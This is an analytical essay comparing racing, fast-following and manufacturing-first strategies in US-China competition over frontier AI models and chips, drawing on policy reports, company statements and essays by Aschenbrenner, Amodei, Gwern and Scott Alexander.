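# Racing, waiting or manufacturing first: strategies in national competition over AI and chips

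## What it means to race, to follow and to manufacture first

The United States and China are the two main competitors in artificial intelligence (AI), and a handful of companies also compete within each country. They compete over the most capable AI systems, the specialised chips that run those systems, and the businesses, factories and armed forces that will use them. Officials, executives and researchers disagree about the best strategy. Some want to reach each new capability first. Others would let a rival do the expensive exploring and then copy the result. Others would put money into chips, power stations and factories ahead of research. Some people think the race is a mistake for everyone in it.

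Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Governments care about them partly for military reasons. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) gives the example of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, which found software weaknesses that the best human experts had missed. Anyone with such a model can use it to repair their own systems or break into other people's.

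### The three strategies

Racing means spending to reach a new capability before rivals do. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, is a clear example. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the chips that OpenAI uses drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Their computing power grew faster, by about 17-fold. For 2026 the company has committed around $50 billion to computing, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Some of this is ordinary business, since about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 went to answering users' requests and the other half to research and building new models.

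Fast following means letting a rival find what works, then reproducing it soon afterwards at lower cost. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described this strategy to CNBC in April 2025. According to Windows Central, he said that it is cheaper to let others at the frontier go first and build three or six months later, and that Microsoft's plan was to "play a very tight second". A year later he told Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, that there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier".

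Microsoft is a less clear example of a follower than Suleyman suggests. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported that its contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks) and had capped the size of the models it could train. For a time, then, it had to follow. It can also use preview versions of the leaders' models, which few followers can do.

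A manufacturing-first strategy puts chips, energy, factories and wide use of AI ahead of being first in research. The usual example is the Chinese state. In 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, set out an "AI+" programme to spread AI through industry, health care and government. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* cites the programme's target of 70 per cent penetration across the economy by 2027 and notes that such a target is hard to measure. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, describes a national effort to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home and reports more than 540 gigawatts of new power capacity in 2025.

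Published Chinese plans emphasize wide use of AI, but the idea that Beijing has decided to let others go first in research is mostly an inference by outsiders, and they do not all draw it in the same way. JPMorganChase describes a Chinese bet on deployment at scale, while the consultants at BCG (2026) see a "fast follower" approach. Both Chan and Rhodium Group also trace China's choices partly to a shortage of advanced chips, which American restrictions have made worse. Because going first was never fully open to China, it is hard to tell whether its approach reflects preference or necessity.

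A state can follow and manufacture first at the same time, because following is a decision about timing while manufacturing first is about budgets. It can build power stations and chip factories while its companies reproduce foreign models a few months later. It can also try to race while building factories, as the United States has done by subsidising domestic chip plants, but research and construction then draw on some of the same money, engineers and electricity.

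### Compute, models and applications

Observers commonly divide the competition into three layers. The bottom layer is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. The middle layer is the models themselves. The top layer is applications, the products built on those models, such as chat assistants, programming tools and the software that steers warehouse robots.

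Each layer depends on the one below, but a country or company can be strong in one and buy the others from elsewhere. Chan mentions that Airbnb, an American company, runs its customer service agent largely on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese developers in turn trained many of their models on American-designed chips. So a lead in models need not become a lead in useful products, and countries that trail may still benefit from those models.

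Rhodium Group argues that the list "chips + models + apps" is too short. It counts eight layers, including raw materials, electricity, communication networks and devices, and argues that American policy debates focus on the layers where America is strong. China, for instance, dominates the supply of magnets and batteries, which are needed to build robots in quantity. This objection matters most for the manufacturing-first strategy, because much of what that strategy is supposed to win lies in the layers the short list leaves out.

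### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The numbers start out close to random. During training, the developer's computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, compare its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjust every number slightly to improve the next prediction. After many repetitions, the model predicts well. Further training on tasks that people or programs can grade makes it useful for conversation, coding and other work.

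Building a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips running together, the electricity to power them, a great deal of data, and researchers who know how to keep the process from going wrong. It also takes capital. JPMorganChase puts AI investment in 2025 at $490 billion by American firms and $98 billion by Chinese firms. TIME gives the United States the advantage in chips and top talent, and China the advantage in energy. China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2025.

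The cost of finding out what works is easy to overlook. Before the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, researchers try many ideas at smaller scale, and plenty of them fail. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, basic research and models that were never released.

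The case for following starts from that split. A rival that could learn from OpenAI's successes which ideas to use, and so skip exploration entirely, would pay for little more than the final run, about a tenth of the total. Real followers save less than that, because they still have to work out details that the leader keeps secret. If they were saving heavily on exploration, final runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than of the leader's. Denain and Wu checked two smaller Chinese developers that had published accounts. At MiniMax the share was about 23 per cent, which fits the idea, but at Z.ai it was about 12 per cent, close to OpenAI's. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so it is weak evidence either way.

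All this spending produces a file. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, has about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that comes to 3 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Moonshot published the file in November 2026, making Kimi an open-weight model, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes as one whose core parameters are public, so that anyone can download, run and build on it. Running a model of that size still takes a rack of expensive chips, but copying the file costs almost nothing, however much the model cost to develop.

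OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on computers they control, and customers use the models over the internet. A rival who wants such a model has to steal the weights or build something equivalent. One shortcut to building it is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Published papers, staff who move between companies and the knowledge that such a model is possible also help.

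### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips but does not manufacture them. They are made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all the computing power behind leading AI models comes from chips made by TSMC. TSMC in turn relies on ASML, a Dutch company and the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. South Korean companies are the leading suppliers of the stacks of fast memory that a finished AI chip needs beside its processor.

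Export controls, government limits on selling chips, tools or other technology abroad, apply at several points in this chain. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States cut Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, off from TSMC's factories, and American pressure kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. In October 2022 and again in 2023, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have imposed their own controls. Since then, Washington has changed more than once which chips Nvidia may sell to China.

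Chips are harder to copy than models because, although both a chip design and a model are files, the chip still has to be made in a factory. JPMorganChase judges that China can already design competitive AI chips but cannot make them in the volumes that frontier AI demands. A company that obtained TSMC's blueprints would still lack the machines, the very pure chemicals, the thousands of suppliers in dozens of countries, and the tacit knowledge that engineers gain by practice and cannot get from drawings or papers. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories print fine patterns by passing a wafer through older equipment several times, which raises costs and spoils more chips. JPMorganChase's analysts expect no Chinese lithography company to threaten ASML for at least a decade. That is one bank's forecast, and China is spending heavily to catch up sooner, but even optimists expect this to take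 years, compared with months for followers in AI models.

### The position in December 2026

The strongest public models are American. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) to compare models over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind by that measure, and the best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was about six months behind. These figures cover only public models, and the leading companies may have had better private ones for some time.

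The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. Counting smuggled chips, and computers that Chinese firms rent abroad, would raise the Chinese figure, but the American lead would probably still be large.

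### Countries and companies

Saying that OpenAI is racing is different from saying that America is racing, and the two are easily confused. A company has to earn back its investment, but a government can gain from a technology even if nobody at home makes much profit on it, so long as the country's factories, hospitals and armed forces use it.

Open-weight models show how much a state's interests can differ from those of its AI companies. Giving a model away spreads it quickly, which suits a state that wants AI in every industry, but leaves the developer with less to sell. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Giving models away is surely only part of the reason, but some Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed. A state that puts manufacturing first can also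 be home to companies that would race if they had the chips. Chan describes Chinese policymakers as aiming for wide use rather than AGI, yet DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk of reaching AGI, and in July 2026 the founder of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, told employees that it remained the goal.

American technology companies have lobbied against limits on exports and investment, because foreign sales help to pay for their next generation of products. Part of the government would accept the lost sales in order to slow China down. The United States also contains both racers and followers. If Microsoft stays three months behind OpenAI, the country's lead does not shrink, so Microsoft's strategy is of little use in deciding what the US government should do. Microsoft could follow comfortably because OpenAI was both its supplier and its partner. A state that follows a hostile rival has no such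 partnership, and the rival can cut off its supply of chips.

For both states and companies, the choice between these strategies depends on four questions. The first is how much copying costs. Waiting looks attractive if a follower can match a result for a small fraction of what the first developer spent, but it saves little if the follower must repeat most of the failed experiments. The second is whether a latecomer can copy chips the way it copies models. A country that can't will depend on whoever makes them, however good its researchers are. The third is whether a lead lasts. A three-month lead may matter very little if everyone catches up, or a great deal if the leader can use its model to build the next one faster. The fourth is whether developers who fear a close rival cut short the testing that would show them their model is dangerous.

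## The case for getting there first

Americans who want their country to race expect different things from AI, but their arguments have a common shape. As premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it great economic and military power.
2. A lead in AI can grow, or its holder can turn it into a lasting advantage before anyone catches up.
3. China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does.
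4. It matters whose values and rules prevail, and democracies should set them.

So the United States and its allies should get there first, and should keep advanced chips from China in the meantime.

Getting there first gains little if leads fade quickly. An American race could also create the rival that Americans feared, if China would not have built the technology unprompted. The preference for democracies is the only premise that favors America in particular. An official in Beijing who trusted the Communist Party more than Congress could accept all the other premises and conclude that China should race.

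### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member panel that advises Congress, made the bluntest official call for a race in November 2024. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI suppliers a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a much higher bar. The commission also asked for stronger export controls to slow China down while the US raced.

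The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose, because that project was secret and run by the government, while the commission publicly proposed paying private companies. The commission's report described the United States and China as "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. That judgement is about technology in general, so it is little evidence of whether Beijing is pursuing AGI.

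More recently the commission has talked a lot about data. Michael Kuiken, one of two commissioners who discussed the AGI proposal with Axios (2025) in February 2025, is now its vice chair. In August 2026 he called for a national data strategy and described it as the commission's most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The worry was that Chinese firms are collecting factory and vehicle data that can't be scraped from the internet, and that this will help them build better robots. The technology chapters of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, cover data and China's bid to control the AI supply chain "from wafer to weights".

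Keeping the American lead has wide support in Congress, but members do not agree on how to do it. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties backed the goal at a hearing in June 2026. In July, House member Babin (2026) wrote in *Trump sees the China threat* that the race depends on smart policy and not on government control, which fits poorly with a Manhattan Project. In October, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under his director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

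### Aschenbrenner: a two-year lead as a generation of weapons

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, according to a course page from Aalborg University. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. In it he tried to explain why being first to build superintelligence might be decisive.

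Aschenbrenner's main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner then supposes that superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years in AI would become a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons, as large as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

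But China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that the leading country could find submarines with better sensors, sabotage missiles with swarms of tiny drones, and shoot down whatever was left. This is the weakest part of his argument. An AI might design all of that in a data centre, but somebody has to build and test it in huge numbers while China watches, and if the leading country missed one submarine, it could lose several cities. He expects robot factories to do the building, so his argument depends on that forecast too.

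His claims about China are also forecasts. If the party "wakes up" to AGI, he writes, it could build power stations and data centres faster than America and steal the algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He fears that a dictator with an obedient robotic army and police would not have to worry about a coup or uprising, and could rule permanently. He prefers democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and free societies can correct their mistakes.

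He also thinks a large lead is safer than a small one. A country two years ahead could pause for six months at the most dangerous point to check that it can control its systems, which a country two months ahead would not dare to do.

According to Aalborg, Aschenbrenner has since founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion, so he has a financial stake in the boom he predicted. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the forecasts with events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected the US government to tighten security around AI as the technology's importance became clear, but it instead made commercial deals and loosened export controls.

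### Amodei: a coalition that controls the chips

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI. The coalition would secure its chip supply, build quickly, and keep chips from its adversaries. It would gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that backed it, until the holdouts were better off joining. The relevant passage appears in a 2025 critique of racing by Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, on the forum LessWrong.

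Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier, apparently at low cost, and some people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important. When training gets cheaper, he argued, companies spend the savings on smarter models, so the cost of training frontier models keeps rising. He expected that building AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. A smuggler can hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

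On this view, export controls decide whether one power or two will have such systems. Amodei feared that if both countries had them, China would put more of its talent and industry into military uses and pull ahead. If only one did, its lead might last because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, though he called this only a possibility. 404 Media objected that an American AI future and a Chinese one are not the only choices.

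Amodei became more insistent in 2026. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's own research and might be a year or two from building its successors by itself. In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called for tighter chip controls and action against distillation by Chinese companies, which together might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. It also proposed that outside testers examine powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones. Amodei would therefore accept some delay to Anthropic's releases while a shortage of chips held China back.

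Anthropic sells frontier models, and these measures would hurt Chinese companies that compete with it. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Its commercial interest is a reason to check its figures, but does not determine whether Amodei's argument about chips is sound.

### A strong version and a weak one

Amodei complains in his June 2026 essay that people treat AI as a matter of trade policy, with the aim of spreading American technology around the world. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, partly takes that view. Anthropic quotes its focus on "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and applications sold together. The plan also calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls, and Anthropic endorsed both the export promotion and the stricter enforcement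 in May 2026.

Two different arguments for racing are in play here. In the strong version, AI will give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, or a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in 2014 and had world domination in mind. Mateusz separates four claims that racers tend to run together:

- AI could give one superpower this kind of advantage.
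- It would be good for the United States to have it.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the cost.
- Trying is America's best bet even after its rivals react.

A person can believe the first claim and doubt the rest. The last claim is also stronger than the claim that America would finish ahead of China, because a race can leave the winner worse off than if nobody had raced.

In the weak version, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, AI is a very important technology of a familiar kind. The country that leads will sell more of it, influence the technical standards, and have somewhat better weapons and intelligence. Anthropic says that with access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Chinese government hackers could have searched for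 those bugs before American companies had a comparable tool. In that case, a lead of a few months is worth having even if China then catches up completely.

The weak version can also rest on concerns about dependence. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese open-weight models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee had warned against that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions.

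The Huawei example fits poorly with the case for racing, however, because Huawei won those customers on price. The report likewise attributes the spread of Chinese models to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. American businesses are choosing these models even though they are slightly behind. A country that wanted to prevent this might do better to offer a cheap open-weight model of its own, which the report recommends, than to reach the next capability sooner.

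The two versions also justify different sacrifices. Someone who expects the winner to dominate permanently can defend almost any expense and considerable danger. Someone who expects larger exports and better cyber defences has to weigh them against the cost of the race and what the same money would do in factories or power stations. They may also disagree about selling chips to China. A believer in the weak version can favour some sales, since they pay for American research and keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Amodei thinks such sales would give China the one input it can't yet make in quantity.

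### What companies gain by leading

For a company, the weak version of the argument is enough, and the reward for leading comes sooner. Anthropic's account of its industry describes a loop in which the best model attracts customers, and their payments attract investors. The money buys compute, which lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods for the next model. The leading company also attracts talented researchers, who want to work at the frontier.

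A richer company can also afford more failed experiments, and it keeps improving its models while followers try to catch up. A company that matches last year's best model at a tenth of the price may still lose customers with difficult work. This may partly explain why Chinese AI firms earn so much less than OpenAI and Anthropic, even though their models are only months behind.

The loop stops if customers decide a slightly older model will do, as Airbnb did for much of its customer service. It also depends on investors who will pay in advance for years. A leader that has borrowed heavily has more to lose from a cheap imitation than a follower does.

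Executives have often presented their own interest in leading as the nation's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that one danger of regulation was slowing American industry so much that China or someone else moved faster. But *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the leaders of the major frontier developers were calling for a slowdown and for regulation. A company can want rules that bind all its competitors and still spend heavily to stay ahead until those rules exist.

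### "Then what?"

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen thinks advocates of racing haven't explained what America would do with its lead. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), Gwern grants that America might reach AGI a year or two before China, but argues that revealing it would prove AGI was possible, give away something about how to build it, and frighten China into a crash programme. Gwern draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, which began as an effort to beat Hitler to the bomb and continued after it was obvious that Germany had no serious rival project. America got its bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

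Gwern lists some things America could do with its year, beginning with sabotage. Mateusz doubts this would work. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years to prepare, much of that time spent gathering intelligence on the target, and China has more and better engineers than Iran had. Models like Mythos have since made software flaws much easier to find, which partly answers the objection, but getting inside a guarded facility whose staff expect an attack is still hard. China could also use sabotage, and would have the most reason to do so before America reached AGI.

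America could instead ask the United Nations to ban rival AGI projects, and could bomb any that went ahead. Mateusz points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s, when each was close to a nuclear capability that Washington feared. Gwern recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow, which might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but no president was going to do it. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would first make China's missiles harmless. The plan would then depend on the part of his case that is hardest to believe, and America would have to do all this within a year.

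Racers' best answer concerns the option of sharing or licensing the technology. Aschenbrenner described an exit plan in which America, once it was clear that it would win decisively, would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. Amodei's coalition makes a similar offer to everyone outside it. But China would accept only if it believed it could not catch up, because a government one year behind can wait. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that had just gained the power to break it.

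America could also do nothing and enjoy the growth, which Gwern puts at 10 per cent or more a year, but that would do little to decide the competition. If America's economy grew by 10 per cent in a year and China's by 4 per cent, America's would be about 6 per cent larger relative to China's than before.

Two further uses of the year are more promising. The leader could put its AGI to work on better AI, so that when China reached AGI twelve months later, America would be far ahead. Gwern's puzzle depends on the gap closing, which people who expect rapid recursive self-improvement will dispute. The leader could also spend the year making its systems safe, but it can't use the same months for both. A country that pauses for half a year to test its models gives up half of a one-year lead, and the present lead in public models is only about three months. That leaves almost no time for safety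 work, which is why Anthropic talks so much about chips. Its plan can't work until the lead is several times longer.

None of this is a problem for people who hold the weak version of the argument. Anthropic itself says that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. A country that only wants to stay ahead in cyber defence needs no exit plan, just as a car maker needs none, but it does have to keep spending for as long as its rivals keep competing.

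The strong version is left with the claim that racing is the best of several bad bets. If China will build AGI anyway, America can only choose to be first or second, and every item on Gwern's list looks worse if it is second. Aschenbrenner adds a reason to distrust treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so a country that cheated would have gained little by building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could win by cheating with a single secret project.

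Mateusz states this best-bet claim carefully but rejects it, arguing that a decisive advantage is probably out of reach for now and that a failed attempt could leave two hostile powers better armed and no safer. Doubt about a decisive advantage does not refute the claim, because racing could still be worthwhile as insurance against an unlikely disaster. But if China is not already racing, this strategy might make the disaster more likely. Aschenbrenner writes that America must operate "under the assumption" that it will face an all-out Chinese effort, and he admits that he does not know the party's intentions.

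## The case for waiting until a rival shows what works

The best-known version of the case for waiting began as a guess about what Chinese leaders were thinking. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete in November 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely attacked the USCC's call for a Manhattan Project, and Gwern replied in a comment. Gwern opened by describing a country happy to come second. The same reply contains Gwern's question about what America would do with a lead. Larks (2024) reposted nearly all of the comment in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*.

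### BYD and Tesla

Gwern describes Chinese science as rewarding safe, easily cited papers and discouraging daring ones, but doing excellent follow-up work once the government sets a clear target. In his account, the leadership was worried about chips, Taiwan and demographics, and nobody would risk backing a billion-dollar training run without explicit support from the top. He therefore expected China to let the Americans pursue AGI, adopt the results, produce them cheaply at scale and "be the BYD to the Tesla". BYD, a Chinese carmaker, followed Tesla into electric cars and overtook it in sales. The comparison makes following sound easier than it was, since BYD was already making batteries before Tesla existed.

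Gwern's source was Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, who recorded a podcast episode in Shanghai at the end of a three-week trip. The transcript supports only part of the description. Hsu did call Chinese academia mafia-like, but he was talking mainly about his own field, theoretical physics, where senior professors promote their former students and universities count papers and citations. He said the same habits were spreading in the West. He thought they held back deep conceptual work but did little harm to applied science or big experiments, which are closer to training a frontier model.

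Hsu also reported "quiet confidence" among the scientists, investors and technologists he met that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. He described national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them at home, supply the power and keep up in AI, but he did not describe any decision to let America go first. The closest he came to Gwern's BYD was a belief he often heard, that Chinese companies will eventually make anything that is made in a factory.

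Under Larks's post, the commenter 1a3orn described Gwern's version as a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu. Lovely then posted clarifications from Hsu, who wrote that China is not against big breakthroughs and pursues obvious wins, including AI, in a coordinated way. Above all, Hsu wrote, government and industry do plan together to stay at the frontier in AI, including AGI and superintelligence. He added that senior officials are just harder for visionaries to impress.

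Hsu's evidence is also thin, because it comes from private conversations he said he couldn't describe in detail. But Gwern was relying on him, so Hsu's account deserves more weight where they differ. The resulting picture is of a country that is calm about being second and works hard to stay close. In a later argument under *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI*, Lovely denied that DeepSeek clearly disproved Gwern's comment. He has a point, since a follower would produce a cheap model that nearly matches an American one. But Gwern expected China to catch up "a few years later" and DeepSeek took months, which suggests that Gwern had the timing wrong.

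### The argument in steps

The case for waiting can hold even if the assessment of China is wrong, because any state or company could use the strategy. The argument has six steps, each of which can fail.

1. Somebody else will pay for discovery. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, whether or not anyone copies them. This would change if investors lost patience, if governments agreed on a pause, or if copying became so cheap that discovery no longer earned back its cost.

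2. The follower will see when the leader succeeds. A company that wants revenue has to sell its model, and then anyone can test it. Followers would miss the signal if the leader kept its best model for its own researchers, or if the leader were a secret military project.

3. Knowing that something works is valuable in itself. Researchers stop wondering whether to give up, and governments that would not fund a gamble will fund a known result. Hsu tells the story of Yu Min, the father of China's hydrogen bomb, who by his account worked out the crucial mechanism without any help from spies. China tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first atomic bomb, while the United States had needed more than seven years. Such knowledge helps much less where doubt was never the obstacle. Everyone knows that ASML's EUV machines work, and ASML is still the only company selling them.

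4. Copying skips the dead ends. But a finished model shows what it can do without showing how its developers made it, so a follower may still have to go through many of the same failures. The spending of MiniMax and Z.ai points both ways on how much followers really save.

5. The delay does little harm. A hospital that gets a useful model in June instead of January loses five months of benefit and can then catch up. Waiting is a mistake if the leader can do something irreversible in those months. It might use its model to build much better ones, or use something like Mythos to break into networks that the follower has no comparable tool to check.

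6. The money saved buys something durable. Power stations, chip factories and loyal customers can outlast any single model. This step fails if nobody redirects the money. If Alibaba spends a billion dollars less on research, Beijing does not automatically get a chip factory. It also fails if the leader earns enough from being first to buy the same things.

Someone who wants to race can accept nearly all of this and still refuse to wait, because of the fifth step. A one-year delay does little harm if AI develops like most technologies, but it would be catastrophic if the first superintelligence decides the whole competition.

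### Alexander's version

In November 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander described a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow" in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. America had about ten times China's compute, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. In his account, China is trying to catch up in chips and expects to take ten years. Until then it accepts worse models, and uses smuggled chips and stolen methods to stay one or two years behind instead of four or five. It hopes to win on applications, for example by having the equivalent of GPT-6 run factories and fly drones while America has GPT-7 answering questions in a data centre.

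Alexander says in a footnote that his account comes mostly from personal conversations, though he adds that two other analysts reached similar conclusions. Like Gwern's, then, it is an outsider's reconstruction. It fits Hsu's corrections better than Gwern's does, because in Alexander's account China is waiting only on models and is trying to catch up in chips as fast as it can.

Alexander argues that the plan makes sense only if superintelligence is not near. If American systems reached it a year or two before Chinese ones, China's robots and drones would no longer look so impressive. He concludes that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, with the notable exception of Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek.

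He is probably right about what the plan requires, but the conclusion about Beijing's beliefs is weaker. A government that expected superintelligence but could not get enough chips would also build chip factories and accept a lag in the meantime. The difference is that it would probably pool its scarce chips in a single project instead of leaving them spread among competing companies. Whether Beijing pools its chips would be better evidence of its beliefs than the lag is.

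Alexander doesn't expect China to compete seriously in compute until around 2035. After that, he thinks it will probably have a large advantage, because it has more factories and energy, and because its government could make Huawei sell chips at little profit while Nvidia charges far more than its chips cost to make. Whether waiting works for China therefore depends on when superintelligence arrives. China would be behind at a critical time if it arrived in 2030, but if it hasn't arrived by 2035, Chinese chip factories could overwhelm the lead America had spent a decade defending. Alexander writes that America would then be "in trouble" and that he knows of nobody with a great plan for that situation.

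The lag in public models was about three months in December 2026, much shorter than he described. That makes the bet look safer for China, although nobody outside the leading companies knows how far ahead their private models are.

### Microsoft, a few months behind

Microsoft's executives have publicly explained why they follow rivals, which no government has done. In an April 2025 interview, republished by NBC San Diego as *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, Suleyman gave two reasons besides the lower cost: Microsoft had no need to duplicate OpenAI's work, and a later model could be aimed at particular uses. He also called it "absolutely mission-critical" that Microsoft should be able to do AI self-sufficiently in the long term.

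By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, so it was helping to pay for the leader's discoveries. It also got more than a view of the finished product. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*, Microsoft holds licence rights to everything OpenAI builds through 2032.

Microsoft began building competing frontier models almost as soon as a new agreement allowed it to in late 2025. Its "superintelligence" team, formed that November, released its first public models within six months. By June 2026 Suleyman was talking about catching up, and in Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* he says that the company has the resources to make sure it does. Microsoft was designing its own chips, and he refused to let his researchers distil other companies' models, although distillation is one of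 the cheapest ways to follow. Albergotti had already suspected in April that Suleyman's praise of second place was partly "cope" and that he would rather be leading.

In November 2026, however, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, again described the lag as deliberate. According to Monitor's *Microsoft* (2026), a Slovenian report on his appearance at the New York Times DealBook Summit, he said Microsoft's models were three to six months behind. He considered that acceptable as long as Microsoft could make them with 5 to 20 per cent of the compute that the most capable models need.

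Microsoft has offered some evidence that it can follow rivals using less compute. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) reports that Suleyman told employees in October that a new base model had beaten the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a quarter of the training compute. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, before its developer teaches it to hold a conversation or carry out tasks.

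Suleyman made a more modest claim in public a month later. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's base model on OpenAI's test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, and called this "in the same ballpark" as OpenAI's base model. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in July, about three months before Microsoft's base model came out, which is consistent with the policy.

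These figures don't show that an outsider could do the same. The one-quarter figure compares the training of two models and leaves out earlier experiments. Part of the saving may come from training later, with better methods that OpenAI can also use for its next model. Suleyman's comparison drew on technical information that Microsoft has about OpenAI's models because it is a partner.

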